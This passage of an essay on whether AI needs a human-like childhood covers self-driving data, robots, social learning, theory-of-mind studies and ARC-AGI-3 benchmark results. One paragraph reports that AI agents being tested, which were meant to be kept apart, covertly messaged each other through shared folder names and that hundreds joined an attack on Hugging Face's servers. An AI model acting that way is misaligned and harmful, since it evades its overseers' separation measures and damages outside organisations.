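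AlphaStar's success is weaker evidence about work outside computers. StarCraft is already a program, so its simulator is perfect. The tests were also short. The final version played 30 games with each race under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and study its weaknesses.

### Learning to drive

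Driving has no perfect simulator, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that this was a large part of why self-driving cars were taking so long. Companies had to put fleets on the road to gather experience, and their simulations were only as good as their knowledge of how traffic behaves. AlphaZero had learned chess in nine hours, but Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, still did not match human drivers after 14 years of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, of which 27 had already failed.

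They thought it was not obvious that machines would drive as well and as cheaply as people even by 2043, though commercial success within the decade would not have surprised them. By late 2026 Waymo had a large commercial service. In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a monthly record for the state, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. But its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so matching the cost of a human driver may be harder than matching the skill.

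Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
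| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo chose the method, but it publishes the crash reports it used so that others can check the results. The human figures leave out freeways and account for Waymo driving more in some parts of a city than in others. For the last row, Waymo raised the human rate because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

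An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that, over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles have tripled as its fleet has grown (Enrico, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, 2026), but the rate per mile fell, and most of the crashes were minor.

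Machines have therefore learned to drive more safely than the average person, at least on city streets in the places where Waymo operates. They have also driven far more than any learner. A teenager who practises for thirty hours at 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. Waymo's cars have driven 300,000 times as far without a driver. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles using its driving software, which they have to supervise. That is 11 million times the teenager's distance.

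These ratios exaggerate how much practice the systems needed. Waymo logged its driverless miles after deciding that the cars could do without a driver, so those miles are more like a taxi driver's career than driving lessons. The teenager also starts with years of other experience, though Byrnes doubts that this explains the whole gap.

The post gives a 60 per cent probability that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Driving without a break for two years at 30 miles an hour would cover about 526,000 miles. Waymo said in an earlier update that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, so it could collect that much in a day.

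Waymo's fleet gains real-world driving experience quickly because many cars drive at once, although no single car drives faster than a person would. Waymo says the fleet's total mileage equals more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, which works out to about 900,000 miles per lifetime. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives a lifetime's worth of miles every day and a half.

Developers need many miles to test whether a self-driving car is safe, as well as to train it. Human drivers have a crash that causes serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. Even with no such crashes, a company's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles before the company could be 95 per cent confident that they beat that rate. Driving that far would take one person 16 lifetimes, but it takes Waymo's fleet less than four weeks. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw this kind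 of reliability as the obstacle. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes him saying that his Tesla "looks like it does everything" but still had a long way to go on reliability.

### Why driving took so long

Waymo's engineers have replaced hardware and software over about 17 years of work on self-driving, and many cars gathered experience at the same time. A sceptic could point out that people are roughly 17 when they learn to drive, but Waymo's years were not spent raising a single learner. Adding cars would not have helped if the system had needed to go through the stages of a human childhood.

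Some of the delay came from limits unrelated to practice, such as the need for a car's computer to be small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is thousands of times fewer than the number of connections in the brain. The post argues that this limit is probably a major reason self-driving systems need so many miles. It also means that beyond some point, making a given car much safer would require a better computer rather than more driving. Both companies already supplement real driving with simulated miles, so a lack of simulators is probably not the main problem.

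Radiology is a useful comparison because hospitals already had large stores of images that a computer could study in parallel, without waiting for new patients. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, because it would get much more experience than they do. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found in 2023 that the roughly 200 approved programs assisted radiologists rather than replacing them, and that job advertisements for radiologists had risen.

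They quote Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology, on what went wrong. Hospitals kept their data locked up, and a program that worked in one hospital might fail in the next. Radiologists, unlike programs, could remember a rare condition after seeing a single example. Radiologists also spent much of their time discussing findings with other doctors. None of these problems comes from a need to practise in real time, so AI's slow arrival in driving or any other job is weak evidence for that constraint unless one can rule out the other causes.

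### Robots

Walking looks like a skill that machines would have to practise as babies do. In 2023, robots that learned it that way walked poorly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a DeepMind robot that played football using a single neural network. Despite extensive training in an accurate simulation, it walked slowly for its size and often tripped on flat ground. Boston Dynamics robots could run obstacle courses, but they used control rules that engineers had written over thirty years, not neural networks.

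Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this as a sign that the algorithms were missing something, and compared the robots with ants, which have only about 250,000 neurons. They may be right, but ants also count against the argument about practice. An ant walks almost as soon as it emerges as an adult, with very little training. So an animal or robot can walk well without long practice if its genes or its engineers supply the control rules. A human baby's slow progress shows how humans learn to walk, but we can't infer from it how long the skill takes in general.

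Manual skills, such as folding clothes or assembling parts, are harder to write rules for. Developers can instead have people guide a robot through a task and train a model to imitate them. If this took 10,000 hours of demonstrations, one teacher working forty hours a week would need almost five years, but 250 teachers with 250 robots could finish in a week. At $25 an hour, wages would total $250,000 either way. If the robot needed a hundred times as much data, wages would rise to $25 million, which a large company could pay, and 25,000 teachers could still finish in a week.

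The real cost would be higher because robots break, someone has to put the clothes back in the basket after every attempt, and different homes and factories would require different demonstrations. These are good reasons to expect robots to improve more slowly than programs that play chess or write code. But developers can solve these problems by hiring more people and building more robots, which would not help if each robot had to develop over years as a child does.

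Parallel practice is least useful where every attempt takes a person's time and a mistake could do serious harm. Sanders found it hard to imagine a machine becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children. He thought it might first become excellent at research and then apply what it had learned to teaching swimming, without any children drowning in the process. A machine could also study recordings of good instructors before it taught anyone. It could then teach in a thousand pools at once, but each child would still take weeks to learn to swim, and parents would have to trust it.

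## Growing up among other people

Many psychologists think that most of childhood depends on other people, much as a child learning to swim needs a teacher in the pool. If a machine also had to learn from people who corrected it and shared its activities, it could learn no faster than human conversation allows, however fast its chips were.

### What other people do for a child

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1920s and 1930s that children first do difficult things with help and later do them alone. He called the range of things a child can do only with help the zone of proximal development. A girl who can't finish a jigsaw alone may manage it if her father suggests starting with the edges, and next time she may start there without him. Sociocultural theory, which grew out of Vygotsky's work, treats learning as part of everyday family activity between novices and experts,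 as *How do parents scaffold their autistic children’s bilingual language interactions* explains.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has emphasised joint attention. Towards the end of their first year, babies begin to follow an adult's gaze or pointing finger and to notice that they and the adult are attending to the same thing. This helps them learn words, because an adult who says "cup" in a kitchen could be talking about almost anything in it. In 1993 Tomasello and two colleagues distinguished three ways of learning from others: imitation, instruction and collaboration.

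Much of a child's learning depends on caregivers. When a baby acts on something, caregivers often respond with a word, touch or gesture that fits what the baby is attending to, according to *Unpacking Multimodal Verb Input in English*. The baby's behaviour therefore affects what the caregiver teaches. Parents also correct children without meaning to teach, as when a child says "he goed" and the parent answers "yes, he went".

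Some theories explain grammar in a similar way. In an example from *Experimental investigations on children's early structural representation*, a child hears "I push it", "I throw it" and "I hit it", each time from someone acting on an object. The child generalises to a pattern, "I ACTION it", then combines this with "she ACTION it" to get "X ACTION it", and finally arrives at "X ACTION Y". These theories are called constructivist because the child builds grammar from particular phrases and their uses.

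In *Constructing language* (2026, published online in June 2025), Rowland, Westermann and colleagues propose a constructivist framework with four components and argue that theories built on it would explain how children's language changes as they develop. The framework is a guide for future theories, and the paper does not report an experiment comparing children with machines. That comparison is prominent in *Brains over Bots* (2025), a press release about the paper from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. According to the release, children learn language faster than AI because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. They get matching signals from several senses at once, and they create their own opportunities to learn by crawling towards toys or pointing at things. Each new social or physical skill also changes what they can learn next.

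The release adds that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. This figure, too, seems to measure the amount of training text rather than calendar time. Several of the advantages in the release, such as touch and movement, are not social, and a machine could have them without a family.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives caregivers a different role. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, she says that a protective caregiver lets a child try many things without worrying about the consequences. Young children learn best through play and exploration. School-age children do better with something like an apprenticeship, in which they attempt a skill, watch a teacher do it and get feedback that is sometimes harsh. If a caregiver's main benefit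 is safety, a simulator can provide some of it, since a program that crashes a simulated car can start again.

### Culture without caregivers

In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna argue that individuals are clever largely because of the tools, ideas and habits of thought their societies have accumulated over generations, such as counting systems and fractions. No one invents these afresh, and anyone who had to invent them would seem far less intelligent.

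Their theory also explains why childhood is so long. As useful knowledge accumulated, people who could absorb more of it did better, and natural selection favoured larger brains. Big-headed babies were hard to deliver, so pregnancy became shorter, and childhood became longer to allow more time for learning. Henrich and Muthukrishna support this with computer models in which brain size, length of childhood and the stock of knowledge grow together.

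If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right, the length of childhood reflects how much children have to learn from other people and how slowly they can take it in. A machine could need to learn the same things but take less time, because it can read faster. But some of what children learn is not written down, including motivations, emotional reactions and habits of attention, which they pick up by living with people.

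The claim that a learner needs what a culture has accumulated is easy to confuse with the claim that it needs caregivers to raise it. Evidence from children can rarely show which is true, because the same people usually provide both the culture and the care.

Deaf children who grow up in hearing families that know no sign language have caregivers but no established language that they can perceive. Many invent their own gesture systems, known as homesign. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* points out that this challenges the assumption that children need a fully developed language around them. But homesign systems are usually much simpler than established languages, so inheriting an established language still matters a great deal.

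Language models have no caregivers, but they get from written records much of what Turing and Collins thought a mind could get only by living in society.

### Lessons from paid experts

Models learn from people's judgements as well as from written records. After pretraining, developers pay people to compare a model's answers and say which is better. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each judgement can therefore affect many later answers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people who rate answers in the tens of thousands.

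Specialists provide more detailed help. Patel wrote in June 2026 that each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts, who produce example answers, explain their reasoning and write marking guides. Lawyers draft realistic securities filings, for instance, and management consultants write sample market research.

Patel supports this with job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data. A listing for Conversations with Tyler describes Mercor as hiring poets to grade verse and economists to build evaluation frameworks. These descriptions confirm what kind of work people do, but not how many people do it. Patel's figure is compatible with the estimate from Farrell and colleagues, because 30,000 people could provide 300 experts for each of 100 skills. But Farrell and colleagues were counting people who rate answers, so the comparison shows only that Patel's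 figure is plausible. Confirming it would take payroll records from a data supplier or an AI company.

Whether this work counts as social scaffolding depends on which part of scaffolding matters. The work includes help and correction. Feedback based on a marking guide also responds to what the learner does, because it addresses whatever answer the model has just produced. Demonstration, practice and feedback are also the main elements of the apprenticeship that Gopnik recommends for school-age children. A sceptic can fairly say that models still depend on large numbers of human teachers.

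But the teacher and the learner don't have to interact. An expert writes a marking guide once, and a program can then apply it to the hundreds or thousands of attempts the model makes at each task. Hundreds of experts can also work at the same time, as can the people who demonstrate tasks to robots. Expert-written data provides scaffolding without the slow part, which is the shared activity where teacher and learner pay attention to the same thing and adjust to each other.

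### Libraries that act

Farrell and colleagues argue from this dependence on people that large models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than intelligent agents. Co-author Cosma Shalizi defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind (Shalizi 2025). A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises what millions of people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the letters of earlier applicants.

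Farrell and colleagues contrast this with people and other animals, which are agents. An agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. They accept that a machine might do this one day, but deny that making current models larger will achieve it. As evidence, they cite the false statements that models produce, arguing that these occur because models have no conception of truth.

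Cowen objected in the October 2025 interview that the theory ignored newer models, which reasoned through problems and had begun to make small discoveries. Gopnik replied that these models reproduce patterns of reasoning from text. Gopnik compared asking whether a model knows more than a lawyer to asking whether a library knows more than its readers, and said a system would be impressive if it designed experiments and found out something about the world that nobody around it knew.

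Systems have since done this, at least on computers. Qiushi Engine found better training methods for the BabyLM competition. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) reports that OpenAI coordinated about 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No library contained that solution. Gopnik's remaining point is that two-year-olds experiment with physical objects, and robots are still much worse at that than language models are at text.

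AI agents have also done things that nobody asked them to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing and meant to keep apart discovered that they could leave each other messages in the names of shared folders. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

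Eichhorn and colleagues studied such behaviour under controlled conditions by giving five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions each. An agent could choose a few inputs, see the outputs and then write code to predict the rest. Always guessing the average would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1. Some groups had a message board. Their instructions mentioned the board but not the other agents, and did not tell them to use it.

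When all five agents had the same functions and could test each one eight times, Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it. Two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, each gained about 0.1. The other ten models gained little or nothing, and several never posted. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their queries until it had worked out which inputs mattered, and they divided the remaining tests among themselves.

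Research on human social learning predicts that people turn to others more when the others' information is relevant and when their own is scarce. The models that communicated did post more when shared functions made the others' information relevant, although the effect was statistically clear only for Sol and Astra. Scarcity had a mixed effect, because Sol and Astra posted less with four tests per function than with eight or sixteen. The setting was easy, since every group consisted of identical copies with no reason to deceive one another.

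This makes it hard to maintain that such systems are technologies rather than agents. They are built from other people's writing, as Farrell and colleagues say, but they also gather evidence, revise their predictions and choose their own means. In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi nonetheless repeated that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. The word "self-motivated" makes this claim easier to defend, because the agents in these cases were still working on tasks set by people. But general agency requires the competent pursuit of goals, wherever the goals come from.

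Agents that can communicate do not necessarily learn well from one another. Jha and colleagues put ten agents in a game with 25 options, each with a different average payoff. In each round, an agent could look at another agent's last choice and payoff before choosing. A simple hand-written algorithm earned more when it could do this. Three small language models did not clearly benefit, and they earned 30 to 52 per cent less per token, though the drop was statistically clear for only one of them.

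For that model, GPT-OSS-20B, a copied option was better than the agent's own best find 93 per cent of the time. But the group settled on a few good options and stopped looking for better ones. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe the same problem among people who are too closely connected. Over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but after Ford's cheap petrol car appeared in 1908, electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century. Because human societies fail in the same way, this failure is poor evidence that the models lacked an upbringing.

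### Understanding what others believe

A more direct test of the social premise is whether models understand other people. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and reasoning from their point of view. In the standard false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble, and from about the age of four most correctly say the basket.

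Models may have read many versions of this story, so Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the task. They told the model what each character should end up believing, and the model had to produce those beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief, for example, the model had to send her away before moving the marble. Harder tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, or several goals at once. Forty people did the same tasks with a click-and-drag display.

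The table shows how often the four stronger models succeeded on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, and how often they could answer questions about equivalent stories.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

People did significantly better than the first two models and significantly worse than GPT-5. Their results were not clearly different from those of Sonnet 4.5. Three of the models, but not GPT-5, were much better at following a story about false beliefs than at creating one, so question-and-answer tests would have overstated their ability.

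People were more consistent, however. Slater and colleagues wrote versions of the same tasks set in a hotel, a hospital and three other places. The setting should make no difference, but on the false-belief tasks, people's success rate typically varied by about two percentage points between settings, and GPT-5's by about four. This suggests that the model relies partly on how a scene is worded. The human group was also not a demanding standard, because it consisted of paid online participants who had passed two simple tasks. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

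*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on over 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 46 types of psychological task. The best models answered more than 80 per cent correctly, and most models did very well on emotions and desires. But on questions about what another person can see or otherwise perceive, the median score was only about 20 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the typical model was probably making a systematic mistake, perhaps by ignoring the other person's position.

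That would fit the idea that models lack something babies get from looking at things with other people. It could equally come from poor spatial reasoning, or from the instruction to answer immediately, which left no room to work through the scene. Tong and colleagues also did not test a separate group of people. Human annotators set the correct answers, and the researchers revised or discarded questions that caused disagreement, so the test does not measure how often ordinary people would make the same mistakes.

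Working with a partner also requires finding out what the other knows. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of agents puzzles in which neither had all the information or tools. In one, an agent that could see a row of abstract shapes had to describe them to another that could place them. Pairs succeeded at this 34 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 96 per cent for people in related experiments. Pairs also did worse than people at giving directions on a map, with 55 per cent against about 87. They found the differences between two scenes 80 per cent of the time, within the human range of about 70 to 85.

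The model in these pairs was GPT-4o, which was more than two years old by then, and the human figures come from studies with different materials. The agents' mistakes are more informative than their scores. They often repeated an approach that had already failed, or agreed with a partner when they should have checked. Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions aimed at each of the six common types of failure, and average success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. The instructions therefore partly corrected a social weakness without giving the agents any more experience of other people.

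### What would support the social premise

Models' scores on tests of social understanding have risen quickly without anyone raising a model from infancy. In Tong and colleagues' results, early models from 2023 scored around 50 per cent, and the best models of late 2025 scored over 80 per cent. The rise does not show that stored text was enough, because developers were also buying more human feedback and expert data over the same period.

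An experiment could separate the effects of live interaction from those of stored culture. One copy of a model would spend months working with people who responded to what it did. A second copy would train on complete recordings of those sessions, receiving the same words and corrections but unable to influence them. If only the first copy became better at handling strangers, disagreements and misunderstandings, and extra recordings did not help the second catch up, live interaction would be teaching the model something that stored culture cannot.

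Even that would not mean a model needs a long childhood, since it can talk to a million people at once. For the years to matter, a long relationship with a few people would also have to teach something that many short conversations could not. That is conceivable for skills such as earning trust or knowing when to raise an old quarrel, where the consequences of a remark may take months to appear. The BabyLM interaction track did not test this, because its teachers were other language models and its students were very small models. A fair test would use a capable model, keep the total amount of conversation the same and vary only how long each relationship lasted.

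## Learning an unfamiliar task on the spot

An adult can usually work out an unfamiliar ticket machine or a new card game within minutes. A supporter of the developmental argument can say that childhood produces this ability, and that a machine without a childhood will be unable to handle any situation its training did not cover. The fact that machines train slowly makes this plausible but does not prove it, because a system that learned slowly in training may learn quickly in use.

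### How a model learns while its weights stay fixed

In-context learning is possible because the activity inside a language model depends on the whole current session, so a new example can change what the model does next even though its weights stay the same. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) identified one simple mechanism, in which some parts of the network find an earlier appearance of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If an unusual surname came after "Dr" on the first page of a document, the model becomes more likely to predict that surname after "Dr" on the ninth. Pretraining favours mechanisms like this because documents are full of names and notations that appear nowhere else.

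OpenAI researchers drew wide attention to language models' ability to learn an unfamiliar task on the spot in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues described tasks to GPT-3 in words, sometimes with worked examples, and never adjusted its weights. GPT-3 got about 34 per cent of three-digit additions right without an example, 66 per cent with one and 80 per cent with several. Smaller models gained much less from examples.

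It is hard to say how much GPT-3 learned from the examples, because its training data included a lot of arithmetic. The examples may only have indicated which existing skill to use. To test whether a model can learn something new within a session, researchers need a task that cannot have appeared in its training data.

### A language from one book

The Kalamang language suits this kind of test because fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea speak it and hardly any of it is on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a field linguist's grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. One of the researchers learned Kalamang from the same material. The team scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with a correct one.

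| Learner | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model, 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person with the same material | 51.6 | 57.0 |

None of those models could process the whole book at once, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could. In 2024, Google reported that it translated English into Kalamang about as well as the person did, but was weaker at translating Kalamang into English. The human score comes from a single learner, so the comparison is rough.

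In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) then tested which part of the book the models were learning from. They separated the translated example sentences from the explanations of grammar and found that the examples accounted for almost all the improvement. A conventional translation model trained on translated sentences did about as well as a language model given the book. They found no evidence that language models could use the explanations to translate, although grammatical information did help with tasks about grammar.

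The models still learned something new within a session. But they learned it from examples, whereas a teacher expects a student to learn from explanations too. It is unclear how much the human learner depended on the explanations, because nobody tested a person with only the examples. The finding is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier.

The Kalamang test's bigger limitation for the developmental argument is that the researchers chose all the material in advance. A newcomer to an unfamiliar workplace has to find out what matters by trying things, but the test did not require this.

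### From puzzles to games

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, not the skills themselves. By this definition, AlphaStar's rank at StarCraft is weak evidence of its intelligence, because AlphaStar needed thousands of years of play to reach that rank. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. Like Bouchard, the foundation defines AGI in similar terms, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

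The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that answered immediately did badly at these puzzles however large they were, and that progress came in late 2024 with models that reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes. The winning competition entry solved 24 per cent of them in 2025 and 91 per cent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

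In both tests, as in the Kalamang study, the solver is given the evidence rather than having to find it. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or how to win.

The designers tried to make earlier knowledge of little use. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, and some things pursue goals. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

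Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has discovered. The games wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes do not help. Luck does not help much either, because the designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a learner needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. Only moves in the game count. Reasoning and tool use do not, according to ARC Prize's documentation, so a player can think for as long as it likes between moves. This measure suits the developmental argument, which is about how much experience a learner needs.

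If a player completes a level in *a* moves and the human baseline is *h* moves, the score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², up to 115 per cent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves.

| Moves compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 115% |
| The same number | 100% |
| One and a half times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
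| More than five times as many | 0%, because the testers stop the run |

Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. Quick play on early levels cannot make up for levels the player never completes. In a six-level game, the first level is worth at most 1/21 of the total, or 4.8 per cent.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by paying 486 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. The data it released later cover 458 of them, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The players had no special training and saw each game only once. Ten people tried each game, and successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

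ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten people finished it, so as many as eight could have failed. momom2, an online critic who read the paper, called the headline comparison of humans with AI "basically p-hacking" in *momom2's shortform*, meaning that the designers had picked the measure to get the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

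A score of 100 per cent therefore represents a typical successful player, who is better than the typical player overall. According to the post *ARC-AGI-3 human baseline now means median, not outlier*, the baseline at launch was higher still, because it was set by an unusually efficient player. The critics are right that the baseline overstated human performance. But a baseline that is too high is harder for a machine to match, so this criticism gives no reason to discount a machine that matches it.

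### Below 1 per cent

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.1. An agent that played six-level games and completed only the first level of one game in ten, at human speed, would score about the same as Opus. In spring 2026, a supporter of the developmental argument could fairly have cited these results as evidence that models were helpless in new situations despite vast training.

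ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recorded games to describe three common failures of the next two models, which had also scored under half a per cent. The most frequent was that a model noticed what a key did but not how that fitted into the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 soon found that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container to the correct side before dipping it.

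Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout* and wasted moves testing a theory from its training data. Dubey and colleagues found that earlier knowledge can mislead people in the same way. The third failure was winning a level without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That theory was good enough for the first level but not for the second, and Opus never recovered.

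GPT-5.5 failed differently from Opus. It often listed the right idea among several others, then kept reconsidering instead of acting on it. ARC Prize attributed this to a weakness in the model, but OpenAI's researchers later found that at least part of it had another cause.

### Two harnesses

To play a game, a language model needs software, called a harness, that shows it each new screen, passes on its moves and determines what earlier information it can still see. ARC Prize used one simple harness for every model, and OpenAI found that this harness discarded information in two ways. After each move, it deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and the short notes in the model's replies. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the session exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for only 42 screens at one character per cell.

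A player with this kind of memory has to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long session instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and produced a sixth as much text.

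Chollet accepted the change in principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The headline's claim was premature, because Sol's 38.3 per cent came from the public games, while Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent on the official test, which uses harder games that ARC Prize keeps private. With the same harness on both sets, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the private ones.

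ARC Prize has since reported results under both conditions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize ran it on 55 private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The table, based on ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, covers four of those levels and gives the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's own memory management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's own memory management |
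|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With its own memory management, Astra scored almost perfectly at every effort setting. The scores differ only slightly and follow no clear order, so the 99.9 at high effort is probably not meaningfully better than the 98.6 at maximum. On the games Astra solved both with and without this memory, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster when it could keep its reasoning.

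Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one by the same news site, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two models had used different harnesses. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. The correction is useful, but the headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's memory management contains no knowledge of the games, so anything Astra learned about a game came from playing it.

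In earlier experiments, people did put knowledge into a harness. ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. Astra's harness, by contrast, helped it get near-perfect scores across 55 games that neither the model nor its developers were supposed to have seen.

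The standard harness score is better for ranking models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant for comparing a model with a person, because the people in San Francisco did not lose their train of thought after each move. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should succeed even with the standard harness, by writing itself good notes. That is a reasonable demand on AGI, but the human players did not have to meet it.

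Even Astra's lower score is above the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimated for the average tester. OpenAI based that estimate on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### Fewer moves than people

A score near 100 per cent already implies few wasted moves, but ARC Prize also compared move counts directly. With OpenAI's memory management and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. On average, it used 51.7 per cent fewer.

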